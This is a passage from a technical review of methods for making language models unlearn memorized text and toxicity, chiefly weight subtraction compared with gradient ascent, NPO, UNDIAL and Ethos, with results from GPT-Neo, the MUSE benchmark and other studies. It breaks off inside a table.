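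Subtraction and gradient ascent took similar computing time, so speed is not a reason to choose one over the other. With up to 32 sequences on two ordinary workstation graphics cards, subtraction took 8 to 27 minutes, gradient ascent 7 to 24, and TAU 30 to 71.

### One recipe for harmful answers and copied text

Subtraction is not the only method that researchers have tried on both kinds of unwanted text. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used a single recipe, GA+Mismatch, against harmful answers and against copying from a Harry Potter novel. Each training step combines three losses:

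$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \epsilon_1 \nabla L_{\text{forget}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla L_{\text{random}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla L_{\text{normal}}$$

- $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the training loss on the unwanted outputs with its sign reversed, so lowering it amounts to gradient ascent.
- $L_{\text{random}}$ is the ordinary loss on unrelated answers to the same prompts. Lowering it gives the model something else to write.
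- $L_{\text{normal}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on normal text have moved from those of the original model.

The weights $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ set the importance of each part.

The recipe nearly eliminated the unwanted text on both tasks. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers fell from 54% to 1% on prompts from the forget set and from about 52% to 3% on new harmful prompts. Yao and colleagues had first trained the model on the novel, and unlearning reduced the share of prompts that led to a leak from 81% to 1%. The completions were then mostly one repeated character. Yao and colleagues consider nonsense acceptable when nobody has supplied examples of good answers.

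The leak rate also fell from 81% to 1% on passages from the same novel that were not in the forget set. Yao and colleagues count this as a success, which it is if the goal is to remove the whole book. But it also suggests that the model learned to produce nonsense whenever a prompt resembled the book. A detoxification method should respond to insults this broadly, but the same behavior is much less suitable for unlearning one page while keeping the next.

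The tasks also called for different stopping points. Yao and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent against harmful answers on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. After 200 batches, the loss on those answers had risen to about 60, but the model still gave harmful answers. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when it produced nothing but blank space. Yao and colleagues recommend training for three to five times as many batches after the loss has reached an abnormal level. A run that long would go much too far under Jang and colleagues' stopping rule for memorized text.

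Bărbulescu and Triantafillou tested GA+Mismatch on extractable sequences in GPT-Neo 1.3B and describe it as worse than subtraction, SGA and TAU on every measure, but their results against subtraction are more mixed. GA+Mismatch had the better dialogue score with 8 sequences (8.51 against 7.90) and with 32 (8.83 against 8.22), and it left slightly fewer extractable sequences in both cases. Subtraction did better on both measures with 16 sequences, and its accuracy was 3 to 7 points higher throughout. The two methods, which had both reduced toxic or harmful text, performed about equally on memorized text. SGA, which was made for unlearning memorized text, beat both on all of these measures.

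*SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides another paired test, though it covers dedicated unlearning methods and not subtraction. It applied gradient difference, which runs gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on a retain set, to both copied text and toxicity. For LLaMA2-7B, both tasks used 200 forget examples and the same learning rate, number of passes and weight on the retain set. The copying score (BLEU, which measures overlap) fell by 95% for short prompts from the Harry Potter books. The toxicity score on a set of harmful prompts fell by only 4%, from 0.103 to 0.099, and an optimizer that also estimates the curvature of the loss did not help.

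Training the model to give refusals worked better on both tasks. It cut the copying score by 93% and the toxicity score by 23% (57% with the curvature-based optimizer). Perhaps refusing carries over more easily from one harmful prompt to another than merely lowering the probability of 200 particular answers does.

These results are only moderate evidence about transfer. The copying score was already low before unlearning (4.6 on a scale of 100), so the model was reproducing little of the books word for word. Jia and colleagues had also just trained the model on the books, whereas its toxicity came from pretraining. Gradient difference did reduce toxicity in a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, from 0.112 to 0.067, though perplexity almost doubled.

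### A fixed target for unlearning

The other direct test of subtraction on the Challenge data comes from Dong and colleagues, who compared it with their own method, UNDIAL. Gradient ascent has no target to converge on, but UNDIAL sets one for every token before training starts:

1. Run the original model on the memorized sequence and record the logits at each position.
2. Subtract a constant γ from the logit of the true next token and leave all the others as they are.
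3. Turn the adjusted logits into probabilities, and train the model to match them.

If the original model gives the true token a probability $p$, the target probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-\gamma}}{p\,e^{-\gamma} + 1 - p}$$

and the other tokens share the rest in their original proportions. Suppose that after "The red" the model gives "kettle" a probability of 0.90 and "car" 0.06. With γ = 3, the targets are about 0.31 for "kettle" and 0.41 for "car", so the model should now prefer an alternative that it already considered plausible. The sentence stays grammatical because nothing pushes the model towards an arbitrary word.

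UNDIAL's updates also get smaller as training continues, whereas those of gradient ascent get larger. In UNDIAL, the gradient on each logit is the difference between the model's current probability and the target probability, so it shrinks to zero as the model approaches the target. Dong and colleagues can therefore keep training without a stopping rule.

However, a small γ may be too weak for strongly memorized text. A token with a probability of 0.99 falls only to 0.83 when γ = 3, so it would still be the most likely token. With γ = 10, it falls to 0.004.

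Dong and colleagues ran the comparison on GPT-Neo 125M. They measured memorization by extraction likelihood with $n = 3$, so even a run of three matching tokens counts, and they checked only every fortieth position to save computation. To measure text quality, they had the model continue 5,000 WikiText-103 passages from their first 32 tokens. They scored the continuations with MAUVE, which compares the distribution of machine-written text with that of human text and ranges from 0 to 1 (higher is better). The table also gives average accuracy on six question-answering tests.

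| Method and strength | Extraction likelihood | MAUVE | Repetition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 | 0.035 | 50.3% |
| Subtraction, coefficient 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.305 | 0.174 | 50.4% |
| Subtraction, coefficient 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.515 | 45.4% |
| Gradient ascent, 1 pass | 0.174 | 0.573 | 0.053 | 49.9% |
| Gradient ascent, 3 passes | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.163 | 48.9% |
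| Negative preference optimization, 1 pass | 0.114 | 0.685 | 0.077 | 51.5% |
| Negative preference optimization, 2 passes | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.138 | 42.1% |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 0.010 | 50.0% |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 0.005 | 49.9% |

The fairest comparison is between runs that roughly halved extraction likelihood. Subtraction reached a MAUVE score of 0.305 and gradient ascent 0.119, but gradient ascent had unlearned more. Linear interpolation between gradient ascent's one-pass and three-pass runs gives a score of about 0.26 at subtraction's level of unlearning, so the two methods scored nearly the same. Negative preference optimization, a dedicated method that treats the forget set as examples of bad answers, scored 0.685, and UNDIAL scored 0.674. Both kept over 90% of the original text quality, while subtraction kept less than half.

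This difference hardly shows in accuracy. After the weaker subtraction, the model answered questions as well as before, but its writing was repetitive and rambling. With stronger unlearning, both subtraction and negative preference optimization made the writing collapse. UNDIAL still scored 0.450 with extraction likelihood below 0.02, and even γ = 30 lowered the score only to 0.437. Dong and colleagues got a still better balance by applying UNDIAL only to nouns and names.

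The sample outputs give some idea of what partial unlearning looks like. One memorized sequence is the header of a software translation file. After subtraction with a coefficient of 0.05, the model still wrote header lines about text encoding, but it made up dates and a field called "Content-oji-Date". Much of the surviving text is boilerplate found in thousands of files, so a model could write it without memorizing this one.

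### How far to trust the comparison

There is a possible flaw in the way Dong and colleagues set up subtraction. Their appendix has the formula $\theta - \beta\,\theta_{\text{memo}}$, where $\theta_{\text{memo}}$ stands for the weights of the fine-tuned model. Ilharco and colleagues subtract only the task vector τ. Since $\theta_{\text{memo}} = \theta + \tau$, the formula works out as

$$\theta - \beta(\theta + \tau) = (1 - \beta)\,\theta - \beta\tau.$$

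Taken literally, the formula with a coefficient of 0.05 would shrink every weight in the model by 5% and subtract only a twentieth of the task vector. Shrinking the weights could damage the model for reasons unrelated to unlearning. It would also explain why coefficients of 0.05 and 0.10 had such drastic effects when Bărbulescu and Triantafillou needed λ = 3. But the formula may be loose notation, and long fine-tuning could have produced a task vector so large that a small coefficient was enough. Until somebody checks the code, subtraction's MAUVE scores could well be too pessimistic.

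UNDIAL's own results in larger models also look less complete by Bărbulescu and Triantafillou's standard. With γ = 10 and ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-Neo 1.3B kept a MAUVE score of 0.736, down from 0.781, and its extraction likelihood for ten-token runs fell from 25.9% to 1.6%, well below Jang and colleagues' threshold of 5.68%. But its exact memorization score fell only from 95% to 78%, far above the 33% that is normal for unseen text. The model no longer writes the passages out by itself, but it still predicts more than three quarters of their tokens when given the true preceding text. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou would count a typical sequence at that level as extractable.

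Comparing UNDIAL directly with SGA or TAU would therefore require a common stopping point, and nobody seems to have run such a comparison. Dong and colleagues also report no results on the Challenge data for subtraction in models above 125 million parameters. There is fairly strong evidence that subtraction performs worse than two later dedicated methods, negative preference optimization and UNDIAL, at moderate levels of unlearning in one small model. For the larger GPT-Neo models, the evidence comes mainly from the comparison with SGA.

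### Newer models

Researchers still use subtraction as a baseline. *SEPS* (2025) trains the model on the forget set until it overfits, then subtracts the resulting weight change. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) includes task vectors among eight unlearning methods for language and image models. But no one seems to have repeated the GPT-Neo test on a newer model family with sequences memorized during pretraining.

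The closest recent work, *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studies text that researchers have added to a finished model. It avoids fine-tuning on text the model already knows by taking the task vector from a copy of the model from before it learned any of the added text. Subtracting that vector from the model that has learned the text makes it forget too much. In a test with 1% of TOFU's invented authors, for most of the 30 weights with the largest values in the negated task vector, subtraction moved the model in the direction that raises its loss on the authors it should remember.

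Their remedy is to scale each weight's change by how much the weight matters to the forget set compared with the retain set. For example, a weight with a gradient of size 3 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set keeps three quarters of its change. On TOFU and MUSE, this method consistently outperformed plain subtraction and in many cases beat widely used training-based methods. Subtraction can therefore be competitive when a clean earlier copy of the model exists.

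For pretraining text, such a copy would have to date from before the model was first trained on the passage, and developers rarely release one. *Unmerge* (2026) constructs the forget vector from the fine-tuned model itself rather than assuming one is available.

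## Why did weight subtraction fail on books and news articles?

Weight subtraction left memorized text almost untouched when Lee and colleagues tried it on 7-billion-parameter models for their MUSE benchmark. No experiment has isolated the cause. Subtraction has worked on a forget set of similar size and on another recently fine-tuned model, so the most likely explanations are that it was too weak here or was implemented incorrectly.

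### How MUSE works

Lee and colleagues wanted models whose training history they knew. For news, they started from LLaMA-2 7B, which is older than the BBC articles in the test. They split the articles at random into a forget set, a retain set and a holdout set that the model never trained on. For books, they started from ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data do not include the Harry Potter novels. The novels are the forget set and pages from a fan wiki are the retain set, so a model should forget the text of the books but keep general facts about them. The forget sets contain about 0.8 million tokens of news and 1.1 million tokens of fiction.

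They fine-tuned each model on its forget and retain sets together, and then applied the unlearning methods to the result. They also fine-tuned a fresh copy of each starting model on the retain set alone. This retrained model is the standard of comparison, and good unlearning should bring the first model close to it on four measures:

- **Verbatim memorization** is the ROUGE-L score of the model's continuations of passages, by default up to 128 tokens long.
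- **Knowledge memorization** is the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers to questions about the forget set. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and each answer is a short phrase from the text.
- **Privacy leakage** measures whether an attacker could tell that the forget set was in the training data.
- **Utility** is the score on similar questions about the retain set.

The privacy attack looks at the least probable tokens in each text, because text from the training data tends to contain fewer surprises. AUC is the chance that a random text from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random holdout text, so 0.5 means that the attacker cannot tell them apart. The leakage score compares this number with that of the retrained model:

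$$\text{leakage} = 100\% \times \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

On news, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47. A model that always scores the forget set as more familiar has an AUC of 0 and leakage of −100%, while one that always scores it as less familiar has an AUC of 1 and leakage of about +113%. Lee and colleagues accept leakage between −5% and 5%.

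### Two opposite failures

The table gives their results for subtraction, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO). The last row for each corpus is for NPO with a retain term, which penalizes the model for changing its predictions on text it should remember.

| Corpus | Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
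| News | Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0% | 55.0 |
| News | Subtraction | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |
| News | Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| News | NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4% | 0.0 |
| News | NPO with retain term | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |
| Books | Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5% | 66.9 |
| Books | Retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0% | 74.5 |
| Books | Subtraction | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5% | 64.7 |
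| Books | Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0% | 0.0 |
| Books | NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.3% | 0.0 |
| Books | NPO with retain term | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5% | 44.6 |

Weight subtraction had almost no effect. On news, the 95% confidence interval for verbatim memorization was 54.1 to 62.9 before subtraction and 52.6 to 62.0 after, so the two overlap almost completely. On books, the model still reproduced the novels nearly perfectly. Its knowledge score on books fell by seven points, but the confidence intervals for that score also overlap.

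Gradient ascent and NPO removed the text by destroying the model. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that, after gradient ascent on TOFU, answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always". The answer had zero overlap with the correct one, as it would have had for any other question. On news, gradient ascent also came within a fraction of a point of passing the privacy test, probably because a broken model assigns similarly low probabilities to all articles.

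These zeros depend partly on Lee and colleagues' stopping rule. They checked utility after each full pass over the forget set and stopped once it fell below the retrained model's. Gradient ascent and NPO had already collapsed by the first check. Jang and colleagues' rule, which tracks memorization instead, might have stopped these runs partway through the first pass, perhaps while the model was still usable.

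The benchmark isn't impossible, since NPO with a retain term brought verbatim memorization fairly close to the retrained model's level and kept 82% of utility on news and 67% on books. It still failed the privacy test on both. When Lee and colleagues used ordinary training on retained text instead of the penalty, NPO's verbatim score on news fell to 1.2 and utility was 40.5, but the model still answered many questions about the articles (54.6).

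The introduction to the MUSE paper describes NPO and task vectors, the subtraction method, as "especially effective" at removing memorization and says that both sharply reduce utility. Neither claim about task vectors fits the table. The results section also says that utility fell by 24% or more for every method, although the table shows smaller losses for several. These passages are in the latest preprint version, from 14 July 2024, and may describe an earlier set of results. The table is the better guide because later studies also found that subtraction failed.

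### Later runs made the text easier to extract

Two later papers, *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) and *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026), report results for subtraction on the same benchmark. Each cell gives the score before and after subtraction.

| Study | Corpus | Verbatim | Knowledge | Leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | News | 56.3 → 66.7 | 63.7 → 62.5 | −99.8% → −100% | 54.6 → 50.3 |
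| 2025 | Books | 99.7 → 98.9 | 45.9 → 41.6 | −57.1% → −77.0% | 69.4 → 67.2 |
| 2026 | News | 58.3 → 77.4 | 62.9 → 58.8 | −98.7% → −100% | 54.3 → 47.9 |
| 2026 | Books | 99.6 → 99.3 | 58.3 → 35.6 | −56.3% → −83.8% | 67.0 → 62.6 |

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues conclude that subtraction "fails completely", but it also made some results worse. On news, verbatim memorization rose by 10 points in one study and 19 in the other. On books, the forget set became easier to recognize as training data.

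Subtraction should have had the opposite effect. Suppose the loss on the forget set is convex along the line through the original weights θ in the direction of the task vector τ, which means that its graph along that line curves upwards like a bowl. Then

$$L(\theta - \lambda\tau) \;\geq\; L(\theta) + \lambda\,\big[L(\theta) - L(\theta + \tau)\big].$$

Fine-tuning on the forget set lowers the loss, so the term in brackets is positive and subtraction has to raise the loss. For example, if fine-tuning cuts the loss per token from 0.5 to 0.2, subtracting the vector once should raise it to at least 0.8.

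The loss of a real model need not be convex, and verbatim overlap is not the same as loss. But the leakage score depends directly on token probabilities, and it also moved the wrong way. The scores showed higher verbatim overlap, greater familiarity and somewhat lower utility, as one would expect from *more* training on the forget set. Perhaps the vector was added instead of subtracted, or the evaluation used the fine-tuned copy by mistake. This is an inference from the scores, and nobody seems to have confirmed such an error. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues followed the original implementation, so any fault in it could have affected their results too.

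### Was the subtraction too weak?

In the original MUSE run, by contrast, almost nothing changed in either direction. A very small coefficient would explain that, but Lee and colleagues describe the coefficient in two conflicting ways. Their formula subtracts the task vector once, which means λ = 1. According to their appendix, they used λ = 2⁹, or 512, for both corpora and chose it by the same utility rule that determined when to stop the other methods.

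A true λ of 512 is hard to believe. With an optimizer such as Adam, one early training step changes most weights by about the learning rate, which was 10⁻⁵ here. Multiplying by 512 turns that into a shift of about 0.005, and Lee and colleagues made ten passes over the forget set. Weights in models of this kind are typically around 0.02, so repeated shifts of that size should have ruined the model, but its utility on news did not fall at all.

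If λ was 1, the subtraction was much weaker than the one that worked on GPT-Neo. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou used λ = 3 and a learning rate five times as high. With Adam, these two differences would make each fine-tuning step contribute about 15 times as much to the final subtraction. This comparison is rough because the number of steps also matters.

The utility rule left little room for a stronger subtraction. On news, the model started at 55.2 and the limit was 55.0. On books, it started at 66.9, already below the limit of 74.5.

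Research on other kinds of models also suggests that trying one fixed recipe is a poor test of subtraction. *NegMerge* (2025), which studies image models, reports that the results of subtraction depend heavily on the fine-tuning settings and that finding a good vector can take many attempts. It therefore combines the vectors from all those attempts, keeping only the entries whose signs agree. *Machine Unlearning via Task Simplex Arithmetic* (2025) found similar instability in models that process both images and text.

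### Did the models know the text too well?

If well-memorized text gives a weak task vector, that could explain the failure on books, where verbatim memorization was 99.8 before unlearning. It explains the failure on news articles less well, because their score of 58.4 seems to leave the model plenty to learn.

However, verbatim overlap can understate a model's certainty. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.97, the chance of sampling 128 correct tokens in a row is only about 2%. Greedy decoding is more likely to reproduce the text, but one early mistake can still make the rest of the output diverge from it. The privacy attack separated the news forget set from the holdout articles almost perfectly, so the model may have predicted individual tokens better than its continuations suggest.

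Strong memorization can't be the whole explanation in any case, because subtraction worked on GPT-Neo 1.3B despite its exact memorization score of about 94%.

### Were the texts too long?

The size of the forget sets alone cannot explain the failure. The news forget set is about 250 times as large as 16 Challenge sequences of 200 tokens each, but Ethos, a refined form of subtraction that the next section explains, reduced extraction over 15,000 Challenge sequences. The 50-token prefixes and suffixes of those sequences alone add up to 1.5 million tokens, more than either MUSE forget set.

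The kind of damage also doesn't fit that explanation. When Lee and colleagues enlarged the news forget set to 3.3 million tokens, gradient ascent and NPO reduced the models' utility more. Utility also tended to fall over four successive unlearning requests. They show no results for subtraction in these tests. With 512 sequences on GPT-Neo, subtraction reduced utility but removed most of the memorization, whereas on MUSE it preserved both the utility and the memorized text.

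A continuous novel might still be harder to unlearn than thousands of unrelated snippets, since each page gives the model clues about the next. No experiment has tested this for weight subtraction while holding the total number of tokens constant.

### Does recent fine-tuning make subtraction fail?

GPT-Neo memorized the Challenge sequences during pretraining, while the MUSE models learned their texts through fine-tuning shortly before the test. The best evidence on whether this difference matters comes from *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (Liu, 2026). Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts spoken questions, on 1,000 private and 1,000 harmless questions about invented people, such as a person's phone number and the same person's favorite hobby.

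Liu then tried five subtraction coefficients. The task vector came from the original Qwen model, which had not been trained on the private facts, rather than from the model trained on them. The table shows results after 40 passes of fine-tuning, when the model gave the correct private answer to about half of the questions.

| Method | Private answers leaked | Accuracy on harmless facts |
|---|---|---|
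| Before unlearning | 49.4% | 65.3% |
| Retrained without private facts | 0.7% | 70.4% |
| Subtraction, λ = 0.1 | 43.4% | 63.3% |
| Subtraction, λ = 0.2 | 24.3% | 59.9% |
| Subtraction, λ = 0.3 | 8.5% | 50.4% |
| Subtraction, λ = 0.4 | 3.3% | 42.2% |
| Subtraction, λ = 0.5 | 1.2% | 27.7% |
| Gradient ascent, 10 passes | 24.5% | 65.1% |
| Gradient ascent, 15 passes | 9.7% | 62.1% |
| Gradient ascent, 25 passes | 1.0% | 37.0% |

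Subtraction worked on recently learned facts in a 7-billion-parameter model, and a coefficient well below 1 was enough. But it also lowered accuracy on harmless facts. At a leakage rate of about 9%, that accuracy was nearly 12 percentage points lower than with gradient ascent. Liu thinks the shared wording of the private and harmless questions caused the damage, since both sets are about the same people. The score on a general test of speech and audio understanding fell only from 61.2% to 58.0%, even at λ = 0.5.

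Stronger memorization did not make the private facts harder to remove. Liu also tested the model after 20 passes of fine-tuning, when it leaked 19.5% of the private answers. With λ = 0.2, subtraction removed about a third of the leaks from that version and about half from the one trained for 40 passes. The task vector also included the longer fine-tuning, which probably made the vector stronger.

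*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* also found that plain subtraction with a clean earlier copy made the model forget too much, not too little. Together with Liu's results, this suggests that a vector from a clean copy avoids the problem of text the model already knows. But these experiments differ from the original MUSE run in other ways. For instance, Liu trained only 0.14% of the model's parameters and tested short answers, not long passages.

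A clean copy is not strictly necessary, because the GPT-Neo vectors came from models that had already memorized the text. The main difference from MUSE may be that Bărbulescu and Triantafillou chose λ to reach a target level of memorization, not to protect utility. Testing a range of coefficients on the MUSE models, with one vector from the clean copy and one from the model that memorized the text, would show whether the subtraction was too weak or the vector was poor. Checking that the loss on the forget set rises would also catch a sign error.

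## Can the unwanted part be separated from what the model should keep?

A task vector contains useful knowledge along with the unwanted part. A model trained on toxic comments learns insults, but also slang, loose punctuation and the topics people argue about online, and subtracting the vector removes some of that knowledge too. The vector for a memorized news article also includes grammar, common names and the way journalists write. Several groups have tried to split the vector and subtract only the unwanted part. This works well against toxicity, but it made almost no difference in the one direct test on text memorized during pretraining.

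### Cancelling the shared part with clean text

Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethos*, use clean text of the same kind as the unwanted text. For toxic comments, they take about 23,000 from Civil Comments and add an equal number of harmless comments from the same collection. Their method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the clean text. This gives a weight change $\tau_{\text{clean}}$.
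2. Break each weight matrix of this copy into simple parts by singular value decomposition, $W = \sum_k s_k u_k v_k^\top$. Each part responds to one direction in the layer's input, $v_k$, and produces one direction in its output, $u_k$.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the original model on the unwanted text, and express its weight change $\Delta W$ in the same directions: $S = U^\top \Delta W\, V$. Each entry of $S$ measures how much fine-tuning changed the link between one input direction and one output direction.
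4. Set every entry below 3% of the largest one to zero, and turn the rest back into a weight change $\tilde{\tau}$.
5. Compute the new weights, $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \tau_{\text{clean}} - \lambda\tilde{\tau}$.

The filter in step 4 relies on a conjecture by Gao and colleagues. They expect general knowledge to show up as small entries, because the model already has it and further training hardly changes it, and unwanted knowledge to show up as large entries, because it is new to the model.

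The clean text can help even without the filter. Suppose the clean vector is $c + n$ and the toxic vector is $c + t$, where $c$ is the comment style that both share, $n$ is harmless content and $t$ is toxicity. Plain subtraction with λ = 0.6 changes the model by $-0.6c - 0.6t$. Adding the clean vector gives

$$(c + n) - 0.6\,(c + t) = 0.4c + n - 0.6t.$$

The model now moves slightly towards the style of online comments instead of away from it, and still loses the toxicity. Real vectors do not split this neatly, but the results fit the idea.

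Gao and colleagues tested the method on OPT-1.3B, an openly available model from Meta. They had it write 200 texts from the same opening that Ilharco and colleagues used, and counted those that the Detoxify classifier scored above 0.8. The table shows the results with λ = 0.6.

| Version of OPT-1.3B | Toxic texts | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.5% | 0.222 | 12.5 |
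| Plain subtraction | 1.0% | 0.037 | 16.6 |
| Filter without clean text | 1.5% | 0.045 | 16.6 |
| Clean text without filter | 1.0% | 0.020 | 12.7 |
| Ethos (both) | 0.0% | 0.014 | 12.6 |

Plain subtraction removed nearly all the toxicity but raised perplexity by a third. Ethos removed the rest and left perplexity almost unchanged. The filter alone was no better than plain subtraction. The clean text alone prevented nearly all the increase in perplexity, and adding the filter to it removed only two more toxic texts out of 200. The filter helped more in the smaller OPT models, where it cut the number of toxic texts from 5 to 1 at 125 million parameters and from 11 to 6 at 350 million.

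Some of the benefit may come from fine-tuning on non-toxic comments rather than from cancelling a shared part. Ilharco and colleagues had found that such fine-tuning reduces toxicity by itself, and Gao and colleagues do not report the effect of that step alone.

The gains were smaller for stereotypes. The original GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters preferred the stereotyped sentence about gender in 68.7% of test cases, where 50% would mean no preference. Plain subtraction and Ethos both lowered this to about 62.7%, though Ethos did slightly less harm to the model's preference for meaningful sentences. For race, plain subtraction removed more of the bias than Ethos did. A weak clean vector may be one reason. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned for 8 steps on the less stereotyped sentences and 120 on the stereotyped ones. For toxicity in OPT-1.3B, they used 96 steps for each.

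### Ethos on memorized text

For memorized text, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo with LoRA on all 15,000 sequences of the Challenge set for about ten passes. They applied the filter but left out the clean text. The table compares the results with GPT-2 models of similar size, which were not trained on the Pile. Each cell gives the exact extraction rate, followed by perplexity.

| Version | 125M | 1.3B |
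|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-Neo | 16.8% / 21.9 | 44.7% / 11.3 |
| Plain subtraction, λ = 0.5 | 7.0% / 22.7 | 19.8% / 11.4 |
| Ethos, λ = 0.5 | 7.0% / 22.8 | 20.8% / 11.4 |
| Plain subtraction, λ = 1 | 1.0% / 25.6 | 3.8% / 11.8 |
| Ethos, λ = 1 | 1.0% / 25.7 | 4.4% / 11.8 |
| GPT-2 of similar size | 0.4% / 25.2 | 1.9% / 14.8 |

Filtering had no practical benefit. In the 1.3B model with λ = 1, it improved perplexity by 0.03 points but left about 90 more sequences extractable. In the 125M model, the results with and without filtering were practically identical.

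Plain subtraction, by contrast, removed more than 90% of the exact extraction from the 1.3B model and raised perplexity by less than 5%, compared with 33% in the toxicity test. Perhaps this is because the Challenge sequences come from all over the Pile and don't push the model in any one direction, while toxic comments share a narrow style. That would also explain why the filter didn't help, since there would be little damage for it to prevent. But it doesn't explain the result for the 125M model, where perplexity rose by 17% and the filter still didn't help.

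Gao and colleagues suspect that the filter did not help with memorized text because they used no clean text. Their toxicity results support this, since the filter was also useless there without clean text. They skipped the step because the forget set was already part of the model's training data, so the model did not need to learn the format first. But a clean set for memorized text would not be hard to find. For a news article, it could be other articles from the same newspaper, and for the Challenge sequences, passages from the same sources that the model has not memorized.

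The filter's premise also fits memorized text poorly. Because the model has already memorized the passage, the largest changes would tend to come from the few words it had not memorized, and the filter would keep those changes. Clean text might still help by cancelling the shared part, as it did for toxicity without any filter.

Gao and colleagues included no dedicated unlearning methods in the memorization test, so these results give little basis for comparing subtraction with such methods. Their only measure of utility in that test was perplexity, which might not reveal a loss of accuracy. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou found that subtraction lowered the accuracy of the larger GPT-Neo models by several points. The extraction rate in the 1.3B model was still twice that of GPT-2, and its score on a looser measure that credits partial matches was 22.2%, compared with 15.9% for GPT-2.

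### Comparing the vector with unrelated ones

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, December 2025) describes a method that doesn't require a clean counterpart to the unwanted text. It compares the toxic vector with vectors from other fine-tuned copies of the same model, since whatever the toxic vector shares with them is probably not toxicity.

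For each layer, Damirchi and colleagues compute a matrix $P_1$ that projects onto the output directions the toxic vector changes, and a matrix $P_2$ that does the same for another vector. Applying $P_2$ and then $P_1$ preserves a direction if both vectors change it, but shrinks it if only one does. The eigenvalues of $P_1P_2$ measure this shrinkage, from 1 for a fully shared direction to 0 for an unshared one. They count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue is above 0.85, meaning an angle of less than about 23 degrees between the two sets of directions. They then remove the shared part of the toxic vector and subtract only what remains.

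They tried this on Llama-2-7B with seven other fine-tuned versions of the model, whose training data included physics books and general instructions. Plain subtraction reduced the toxicity score only from 79.1 to 73.1 on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech that is often implicit, but from 51.4 to 17.3 on RealToxicityPrompts. It also lowered average accuracy on four tests of reasoning and knowledge from 35.9% to 31.5%.

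Subtracting only the unshared part worked better in every respect, lowering the toxicity scores to 32.1 and 5.9 while keeping average accuracy above 34%. Damirchi and colleagues think plain subtraction is weak because subtracting the shared part harms the model before λ is large enough to remove the toxicity. In line with this, accuracy fell faster when they compared against only two other vectors than when they used all of them.

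They did not test the method on memorized text, but it could be applied there quite easily, since the other vectors could come from any ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the shared part might leave the passage, or it might leave mostly the noise of one particular training run.

### When subtraction provably works

*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of when subtraction can remove one task and spare another. It analyses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with only one layer. The model sorts inputs into two classes. Each task has its own pattern, a vector μ, and the correct class depends on whether μ or its opposite, −μ, occurs more often among the input's tokens. The other tokens do not affect the correct class.

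The relation between two tasks is the dot product of their patterns, $\alpha = \mu_1^\top\mu_2$. It is positive if learning one task helps with the other (aligned tasks), zero if the tasks are unrelated, and negative if they contradict each other. The edited model is $\theta + \tau_1 - \lambda\tau_2$, which should do well on task 1 and fail on task 2. Li and colleagues prove that:

- for unrelated tasks, any λ of zero or more works, although the error on task 1 can grow with λ;
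- for contradictory tasks, subtraction works if λ is positive but not too large, with an upper limit of the order of $1/\alpha^2$;
- for aligned tasks, the guarantee covers only moderately aligned ones and allows no subtraction at all. At most, one can leave task 2 out or add a little of it.

An experiment with coloured digits shows the same pattern. An image model had to tell odd digits from even ones in two datasets. When colour hinted at the answer in only one dataset, subtraction with λ = 0.6 reduced accuracy on the unwanted dataset to 50%, the same as guessing, and kept 95% on the other. When colour gave the same hint in both, no λ between 0 and 1 was better than leaving the second vector out, and accuracy on the unwanted dataset stayed at 90.5%.

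This is discouraging for memorized text, because a memorized page and the ordinary prose that a model should keep are surely aligned, but the theorem does not apply to text memorized during pretraining. It assumes that the original model has random weights and has not been trained on either task, which is why λ = 0 can count as successful unlearning. If a model memorized a passage during pretraining, the unwanted text is already in θ.

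Li and colleagues also ran a test on books with Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on the first two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice*, and a separate copy on only the first Harry Potter novel. They then subtracted the separate copy's task vector from the model trained on all three books.

| Book | Similarity to the first novel | Fall in ROUGE-L, λ = 1 | Fall with LoRA |
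|---|---|---|---|
| First Harry Potter novel | – | 37% | 36% |
| Second Harry Potter novel | 0.50 | 35% | 24% |
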